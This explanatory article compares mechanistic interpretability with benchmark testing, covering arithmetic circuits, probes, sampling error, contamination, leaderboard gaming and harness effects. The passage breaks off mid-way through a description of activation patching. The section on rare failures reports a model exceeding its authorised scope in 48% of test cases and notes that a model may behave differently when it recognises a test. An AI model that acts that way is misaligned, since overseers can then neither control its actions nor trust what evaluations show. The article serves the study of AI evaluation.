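# Mechanistic interpretability and benchmark testing as ways of evaluating AI models

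## What are the two approaches?

Mechanistic interpretability and benchmark testing are two ways of evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's outputs, which researchers use to compare the performance of different models. Mechanistic interpretability examines a model's internals to identify the computations that cause its behaviour. Researchers apply both approaches mainly to neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators. Developers train these networks instead of writing their rules by hand, so they need interpretability to explain how a network produces its outputs.

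### Neural networks

A neural network consists of a very large number of simple arithmetic units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on computes

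a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant and g is the fixed function. The result, a, is an activation. Once training ends, the weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the network computes its activations afresh each time.

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or short numbers, and turns each token into a list of numbers that passes through the network's layers. The layers consist mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of neurons that work on one position at a time. The last layer scores every token the model could produce next. After "226 − 68 =", a model that is good at arithmetic gives the highest score to "158".

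A model's weights come from training. A training program runs the network on a passage of text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. It does this an enormous number of times. Programmers do not write a rule for subtraction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Knowing how developers trained a model does not settle how it adds, for example. It might have memorised a huge table of sums, or it might follow the longhand method that children learn at school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers both possibilities for one of the company's own models and reports that the model did neither.

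### Benchmarks and behavioural evaluation

Suppose that someone wants to know how good a model is at arithmetic. They can write 1,000 sums, give each one to the model, and mark an answer as right if it matches the true result exactly. If 950 answers match, the score is 95%. Written out, with D for the set of questions, the calculation is

score = (questions in D that the model answers correctly) ÷ (all questions in D)

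and nothing about the inside of the model appears in it. The question behind a benchmark is "how well does it do on these tasks?", and the finished result is a number, together with the tasks and the scoring rule, so that other people can repeat the test on another model. Whether 95% on these sums is good evidence of skill at arithmetic in general depends on how well the test-writer chose them.

Benchmark testing is a form of behavioural evaluation, which judges a model by its outputs. Other forms include red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that bring out harmful or forbidden behaviour, and simulated scenarios, in which testers put a model in a realistic situation and record what it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the interpretability field, describes all such methods as the study of input–output pairs from a finite test set.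 It also describes them as fast, cheap and broad in coverage, because the tester only has to run the model and compare its outputs with reference answers.

Benchmark testing also requires only black-box access, meaning that a tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) places a "grey-box" category between the two, for testers who can see some but not all of the internal information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) shows the strengths of black-box evidence by comparing an AI audit with an investigation of discrimination in a firm's hiring. An auditor can give an AI system as many invented test cases as they like, which they can't do with a firm's hiring staff, and the system's replies show how it would behave in use. The auditor can also reuse a test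 after the developer changes the model's internal design, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form, so the 1,000 sums would work for any model that accepts text.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation produces a model's output. For the arithmetic model, they have to describe the steps between "226 − 68 =" and "158". Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* for Llama3-8B, a small language model from Meta with about eight billion weights. They needed white-box access, which they had because Meta lets anyone download the weights.

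According to Nikankin and colleagues, the model takes in four tokens: the first number, the minus sign, the second number and the equals sign. A few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the model has to produce its answer. In the second half of the network, MLP neurons at that position raise the scores of candidate answers, each according to a narrow rule. One neuron is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others are active when, for example, the first number is even or the result has a particular pattern of digits. No single rule yields the correct answer, 158, but it satisfies many of them, and the small boosts add up to give it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the model relies neither on a general algorithm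 nor on a memorised list of sums.

A feature is a property of the input that a unit or direction in the network represents, where a direction is a particular pattern across many activations. In this example, "the result lies between 150 and 180" is a feature. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation, such as the attention heads and MLPs just described. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the lines that join them, and a circuit as the smallest part of the graph that performs a given task.

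To check their circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced all activations outside it with average values. The circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Because the researchers used only questions that the model already answered correctly, this figure is the share of the model's success that the circuit reproduces, whereas a benchmark score would be the share of sums that the model gets right. A model that failed half of its sums could have a circuit with the same 96% figure.

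Replacing activations in this way is an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal activation or weight to see how the output changes. Interventions allow a researcher to claim that a component causes an output rather than merely accompanying it. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and by less on other sums. Their account predicts this result, since several other rules still favour the right answer.

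It is harder to say when mechanistic research is finished than when a benchmark is. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka ask for a translation of the network's computations into an algorithm that people can understand. Sharkey and colleagues instead say that someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. An account could meet Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's standard but fail this one if it described the steps clearly but didn't help predict which sums the model will get wrong. The bag of heuristics does only moderately well at such predictions. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. They thought fewer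 rules might apply to the wrong ones, but more did. The difference was that the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support when the model failed, which explains the errors, but not very precisely.

Researchers look inside a model because its explanation of how it got an answer may not match its computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found one path that estimates the total at about 92 and another that works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together the paths give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Such an explanation is another output, which a model can learn to produce from explanations people have written, however it computes the answer.

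Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" active in text that contains no sums. One example was a list of academic references, where the model could work out the year of publication, 1995, from a journal's volume number (36) and founding date. When they replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. A score on an arithmetic test would not show that the model uses the same feature for sums and publication dates. However, the researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are ones in which it worked.

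Researchers also disagree about how language models do arithmetic. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), another team presented evidence, again from interventions, that separate groups of neurons produce each digit of an answer, and noted that the field still had no unified account. Some of the variation may be real, since models differ in how they split numbers into tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that handles one digit at a time might work differently from theirs. Some may come from how researchers describe the mechanisms. How much of a mechanism belongs to the network, and how much to the researcher's way of dividing it up, depends partly on whether the inside of a network has a stable structure of its own, as a cell does.

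### Using internals without explaining them

Not every method that looks inside a model is mechanistic interpretability, though people often treat them all that way. Probes are an example. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, 10,000 problems that involved adding three ten-digit numbers, and trained probes on the activations at each digit of the answer. The probes could recover the correct digit even when the model went on to output a wrong one.

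A developer could use such probes to catch mistakes as they happen, and Wen and colleagues built a method that corrects some of them. But a working probe does not explain the mistake, because it shows only that the activations contain enough information for a classifier to find the right digit, not whether the rest of the network uses that information. Barez and colleagues therefore count a probe as mechanistic only once a researcher has used what it finds to intervene on the model. Probes can still be a step towards an explanation. Nikankin and colleagues used them to find the layer where the correct answer first becomes readable, and so learned which neurons to study.

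Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations, raises a similar problem. If adding some direction made the arithmetic model's answers too large, that would be a causal result about its internals, but we would still know little about how the model adds. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists steering among the interventions that can make research mechanistic, but treats showing that an intervention changes a behaviour as a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it.

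Wen and colleagues did go on to propose an explanation, and it shows how much more there is to one. In column addition, the carry into a column depends on all the digits to its right. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11, which gives the hundreds column a "carry potential" of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1. Their hypothesis is that the model holds a noisy estimate of the carry potential and rounds it down:

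estimated carry = whole-number part of (carry potential + noise)

A little noise is then unlikely to change the model's digit when the potential is 1.51, but it can push a potential of 1.98 past 2, making the digit one too high. The hypothesis accounts for the probe results and also predicts which sums the model will get wrong.

### Experiments that vary the input

Behavioural tests, like interpretability, can reveal causes as well as record what happens. A tester who changes one property of the input and holds the rest fixed is running a causal experiment. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka include changes to a network's inputs, alongside changes to the network itself, among the interventions that reveal causal relationships.

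A tester can vary the arithmetic model's inputs by swapping the two numbers in each sum, or by replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols and explaining the code. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites experiments of this kind, in which models that were good at ordinary addition did poorly with unfamiliar symbols or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. Such results provide evidence about the mechanism without an examination of the model's internals. If swapping the numbers changes the answer, the model is not applying one reliable procedure for addition to both versions. But the experiment cannot show which components are responsible, or what they compute instead. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that benchmarks may reveal when a model fails, and sometimes what kind of failure it is, but not why it happens.

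Both approaches can also address the same question. Wen and colleagues' hypothesis about carries concerns the model's internals, but it predicts that errors will cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. Anyone can check that prediction with a list of sums and an answer key. The researchers sorted the model's mistakes by carry potential and found the predicted pattern.

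## What does a benchmark score show, and when does it mislead?

A list of sums and an answer key were enough to check the carry hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about those sums. People usually want to draw wider conclusions from a benchmark score, such as that a model can reason, that it is better than a competitor's, or that it will not do something dangerous once the public can use it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that a score by itself measures performance on one dataset and one problem, and that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions. A score misleads mostly when one of those assumptions is false and nobody has checked it.

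### From test items to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. It treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the answer key. A score of 92% on GSM8K shows that the model answered 92% of those problems correctly. How well that score supports the broader claim that the model is good at mathematical reasoning depends on how well the test's designers matched the task and metric to the phenomenon.

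The designers first have to choose the items, which are always a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. In 12.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the designers took whatever datasets were at hand, and in another 27.0% they did so for part of the test. Datasets chosen this way can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, candidates sit the AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model does with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

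The usual way to mark answers is exact matching, which 81.3% of the benchmarks used at least in part. It is cheap and objective, but it can fail a correct answer that is in the wrong format. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON, a notation for passing data between programs.

The tester also decides how to word the prompt and what tools to allow. GSM8K's creators gave their model a calculator because they wanted to measure reasoning, not arithmetic. A tester who leaves out the calculator will get a different score from the same model on the same questions. Bean and colleagues would therefore prefer to have such choices built into the benchmark.

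Finally, the developer must not have trained the model on the test items. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, says that the whole field depends on "one simple trick", splitting the data into a training set and a test set. Developers may do whatever they like with the training set, while the test set is for ranking the results.

### Sampling error

Suppose that a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly. If the questions are independent random draws from a large pool, and the model would get a share p of the whole pool right, then each answer counts as 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of one such result is p(1 − p), and the variance of the average of n results is p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true share, is the square root of that:

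standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches roughly two standard errors either way, in this case from 76.5% to 83.5%. To halve the error, the tester needs four times as many questions.

Now suppose that a second model gets 415 of the 500 right, or 83%. If the two models had answered separate random sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and a lead of 3 points could easily be luck. But models usually take the same test, and then the tester can ignore the questions that both got right or both got wrong. Let b be the number that only the first model got right and c the number that only the second did. Then

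standard error of the lead = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) ÷ n

With b = 10 and c = 25, the standard error is 1.2 points, and the second model is very probably better. With b = 50 and c = 65, the lead is still 3 points, but the standard error is 2.1 points, so the evidence that the second model is better is weak. Both cases give the same two percentages, so a reader who has only those can't tell which case applies. Most readers have only the percentages, since just 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

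The problem is worst for the hardest tests, which tend to have few questions because good ones are expensive to write. Tier 4, the top level of the research group Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, had 48 problems when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on it, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of the older GPT-5 Pro with different software around it each solved six problems, or 13%, but together they solved eight different ones.

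*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when the budget for labeling test items is limited, it is better to collect one label per item than several, even if labelers sometimes make mistakes. The same budget then covers more items.

These calculations measure only how much chance in drawing the questions could have changed the score. They can't correct for a badly chosen pool, and would give the same 1.8 points whether the 500 questions were excellent or irrelevant.

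### The case for benchmarks

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) attributes the speed of progress in machine learning less to deep learning than to three habits of the field. Researchers share their data, share code that anyone can rerun exactly, and compete on challenge problems, each with a public dataset, a measured task and a public leaderboard. Together these habits produce what he calls "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher who hears about another team's result can rerun the experiment within minutes, change one thing, and see whether the score goes up.

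Donoho's evidence is partly historical. Challenge problems had already driven face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human-level performance before deep learning arrived. He presents his larger claim as opinion, and it is hard to test because, by his own estimate, the world's computing capacity grew perhaps 10,000-fold over the same years. But the case for benchmarks depends only on the narrower point that a shared test lets strangers check each other's work. Rival accounts of how language models add numbers have no such test, although some researchers are now building benchmarks for interpretability methods.

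A recent contest is at least consistent with Donoho's view. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that ordinary people can solve without training, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs a yearly competition on a private version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year and that all the winning programs are open source, so next year's entrants in any similar contest can start from them.

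Benchmark results can also disprove predictions, including those of the benchmark's own designers. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to those puzzles, consists of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Its designers expected AI models to need many more moves than humans, even in the games the models finished. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. The designers published the result and withdrew the expectation. An argument about whether models "really understand" games would probably not have been settled so clearly.

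The best evidence that rankings mean something comes from an older experiment. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that the models had adapted to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new images from the same website and the same period, followed the original labelling instructions, and retested a decade's worth of models. They split the possible causes of any drop into three parts:

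total gap = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalisation gap

The adaptivity gap is the harm from tuning models on the old test images. The distribution gap comes from the new images being systematically harder or easier than the old ones. The generalisation gap is sampling error, which for 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point either way.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, far too much for sampling error. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the classifier that set off the deep learning boom, was 64th on the old images and 64th on the new ones. A straight line fitted the results well:

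new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A slope above 1 is evidence against overfitting. A 5-point improvement on the old test became about 5.5 points on the new one, whereas the gains would have shrunk if they had depended on the particular test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and showed that they could recover almost exactly the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidates. So a decade of competition on one test set had produced real progress, and the ranking was trustworthy. But the percentages were not reliable measures of accuracy on images in general, since a small difference in how people selected the pictures changed accuracy by about as much as five years of progress had.

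### Leaked test items

ImageNet's competitors shared a training set, but companies that build language models choose their own training text. Much of it comes from the web, where a public benchmark's questions and answers may also appear. If test items get into the training data, the benchmark is contaminated. A model that has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right will score 76%.

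The simplest check for memorisation is to write a new test and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops, which points to memorisation. However, the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with the largest drops solved many problems they couldn't have seen, so contamination had inflated some scores but wasn't the main reason for them.

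Benchmark builders have responded by keeping questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports record scores only on tasks that it does not publish. But OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* therefore compares scores on the part OpenAI has access to with scores on the rest. On the easier Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it had never seen, which is the opposite of what a leak would cause.

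Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. That is mildly reassuring, but the check is weak. Only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3 had secret solutions, so the 42% has a standard error of about 7 points, and a real advantage of several points could have gone unnoticed.

Another answer is to use questions that did not exist when the model was trained. OpenAI accepts in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, that exposure to old software vulnerabilities may have affected results on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Such a test has to be replaced for each new generation of models. If the questions are kept secret instead, outsiders can't inspect them for errors or rerun the test themselves, so the builders give up part of what Donoho thinks made benchmarks work.

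Bean and colleagues also worry that, even if no test item ever leaks, researchers who spend years trying to raise one score will keep the techniques that happen to suit that test. Recht and colleagues looked for this adaptation in ImageNet and did not find it. It is unclear whether language model developers have also avoided it, because they rarely compete on equal training data.

### Construct validity

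A test can measure the wrong thing even if its questions have stayed secret. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits like personality that nobody can observe directly. They check whether the questions cover all the important parts of the trait, whether scores predict later performance, and whether scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same trait but not with scores on tests of something else. If models' scores on a reasoning benchmark correlated more strongly with their vocabulary than with their scores on other reasoning benchmarks, we should suspect that the benchmark was testing vocabulary.

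Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% came with any evidence that they were valid.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish themselves. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 53.4% describes what authors wrote down, which is an imperfect guide to validity because authors can leave out the case for a valid benchmark or argue confidently for a poor one.

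Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are less comfortable when people use it as evidence of "logical reasoning". The problems also require reading comprehension, and nobody has separated the two. A model might also reach the right answers by a shortcut that has little to do with either. A high score is therefore better evidence of skill at grade-school mathematics than of a general ability to reason.

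Builders can reply that this is a complaint about readers. If the task is the job itself, such as writing a correct database query, a high score needs little interpretation. Careful builders also limit their claims. ARC Prize designed its games to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When GPT-6 Astra almost completed the games, ARC Prize wrote that this was not proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. This reply is partly fair, but benchmarks get their names, and much of their funding and attention, from the broad claim, so builders should expect people to make it.

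### Selective reporting

A leaderboard can also mislead when every score on it is accurate. Chatbot Arena was for some time the most influential ranking of language models. Visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports, which gives each competitor a strength s and assumes that

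probability that A beats B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

A model's score rises more when it beats a strong opponent than when it beats a weak one, and two models can be compared even if they have never competed directly.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could enter many versions of a model in private and publish only the one they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Because every rating depends partly on luck as well as quality, the highest of many ratings will on average be higher than a typical one, even when all the versions are equally good.

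To see the effect in practice, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model without telling the site. One copy got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The 17-point gap is well within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way. With errors of this size, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would be rated roughly 20 points too high on average. Two different versions, both serious candidates for release, got 1097 and 1059. The paper is inconsistent about how much a company could gain. Its summary of the simulations gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the text gives about 50 points for 20.

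The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its organisers. The organisers, LMArena, disputed several of the researchers' claims. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this is better for users. It also pointed out that it publishes only the score of the model that a company releases, and The Decoder reported that it denied that entering several versions automatically helps. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, since companies can still try dozens of versions and hide the failures.

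If a released model's rating came only from votes cast after its release, the lucky part of its advantage would disappear. A company with 27 attempts could still find the version that Arena voters like most, which would deserve its high Arena rating but might not be better at anything else. An experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests as much. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

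### The software around the model

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI then switched on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model.

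ARC Prize defended its harness as fair, saying it wanted a standard setup without any company's special features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When GPT-6 Astra arrived in September, ARC Prize tested it with both the standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface, and a "provider adapter", which lets a model use the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now reports the two results separately.

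The gap is large. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 Astra, its November 2026 successor, at 100%, but Faisal notes that it got there only with the adapter. For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published both scores at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
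|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Which column is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. The higher figure is more relevant to someone who plans to use GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's own software, which includes the memory features. The standard harness is better for comparing models with as little help as possible, though identical treatment isn't quite neutral either. OpenAI trains its models to rely on looking back at their earlier reasoning, so taking that away may hurt them more than it hurts other models. The amount of thinking that the tester allows also matters more on the standard harness, where Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on that setting. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7%.

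Comparing scores across the two columns is clearly misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for building its launch around the 99.9%. The gap between that figure and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% reflects both an improvement in the model and a change of software. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a smaller gain but still a very large one for two months.

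### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was saturated long ago, and current methods reach about 99.87% on it. Even tests that experts designed to be nearly impossible now saturate quickly. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised version, and OpenAI described the tier as saturated.

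ARC Prize's list shows the loss of information. Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between June and November 2026, all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest version of the test, but range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The models were not equally capable, but ARC-AGI-1 had no questions left that could separate them.

A saturated benchmark still shows what a model can do. The ability to solve almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems is striking, even if the next model has it too. But the test is no longer useful for ranking models or tracking their further progress.

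The usual response is to build a harder benchmark, and ARC Prize says its benchmarks have to advance along with the models. This is getting difficult to keep up. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and by September a model had almost completed it, at least with the adapter. Each replacement also interrupts the record of progress, because scores on the new test can't be compared with scores on the old one. Hard tests are expensive to run too, which undermines the cheap replication that made benchmarks attractive. A single evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

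Some researchers have proposed dynamic benchmarks instead, in which people keep adding questions that current models get wrong. However, a mathematical proof from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems shows that progress under such a scheme can stall after a few rounds.

### Rare failures

The failures that matter for safety are often ones that almost never happen. OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their authorised scope when they faced a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. This is a clear improvement, but the 0% result doesn't show how low GPT-6 Astra's true rate is.

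The standard error is no help, because with p = 0 the formula gives √(0 × 1/n) = 0, as if a clean record proved that failure was impossible. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still have a reasonable chance of going unseen. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

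n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 such tests, the rate could still be about 3%, and after 500, about 0.6%. For a model that handles a million requests a day, a 0.6% rate would mean 6,000 failures a day. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million requests, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

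Even this bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the model. Five hundred rewordings of five scenarios provide little more evidence than five tests. Real users will make requests that testers did not anticipate, and some will search for inputs that make the model misbehave, so a low average failure rate gives little protection. When Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, they tried to collect the same kind of pictures from the same source, yet models' accuracy fell by at least 11 points. Safety testers have a harder task because they must guess at conditions that do not exist yet. Even if they reproduce those conditions perfectly, a model that can recognise it is being tested may not show the behaviour that matters.

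## How is a claim about a mechanism established?

If a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, evaluators need evidence beyond its outputs. An account of the model's mechanisms could provide that evidence, but only if the account is true, and plausible accounts are easy to invent. These accounts can be tested unusually well because, as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out, researchers can read and change any number inside a neural network exactly, whereas they cannot measure and adjust every part of a brain or an economy.

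### The steps of an investigation

Researchers start with a narrow behaviour, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The model should already be good at it, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) make a condition of any meaningful analysis in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The researchers then divide the network into parts, such as layers, attention heads, single neurons or features, and propose what each part does. They intervene on the parts to see whether the output changes as predicted, and repeat the test on inputs they did not use to form the proposal. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for this purpose, as benchmark designers do. For a task about who gave what to whom, it contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

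Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish exploring a mechanism from confirming it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. To explore, a researcher changes one component at a time, using prompts that differ in a single respect, to narrow down what each component responds to. To confirm, the researcher disrupts everything outside the proposed circuit at once, across a wide range of prompts, and checks whether the model still behaves as before.

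Sharkey and colleagues describe research that works in the opposite direction. It begins with a concept, such as "this landmark is in France", and looks for the part of the network that represents it.

### Probes

Probes are a common tool for that search. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability:

probability that the landmark is in France = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

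where the a's are activations, the w's and b are the probe's own weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes the probe and leaves the model alone. As with the probes for the digits of a sum, success on new landmarks would not show that the model uses the information, so Sharkey and colleagues say that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

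A feature can be active when a model reads a question without affecting its answer. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active when a model read the question "What is the color of grass?" Both were also active in other text about green, and both raised the scores of green-related tokens. Inhibiting one of them changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other did not change the answer. The second feature seems to concern the codes programmers use for colours, since inhibiting it changed the model's answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from the code for green to the code for blue.

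Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change a model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one was connected to. The test was small, but the result suggests that the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to what it causes.

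### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is the simplest causal test. The researcher switches a component off, by setting its activations to zero or replacing them with their average over many inputs, and checks how the model's behavior changes. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

If ablating a component stops the model from answering "Paris", the component matters, but its role is still unclear. While the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", its activations represent that the text is English, that it concerns a particular landmark, and that the next word should be a place. Ablation damages the model's answer if the component is needed for any of these.

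Activation patching is more selective, because the researcher replaces activations with ones from a similar prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
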